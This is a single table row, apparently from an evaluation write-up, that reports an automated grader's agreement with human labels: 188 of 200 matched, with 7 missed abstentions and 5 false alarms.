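| Grader check | Grader's version and prompt; 188 of 200 labels matched people's, with 7 missed abstentions and 5 false alarms |
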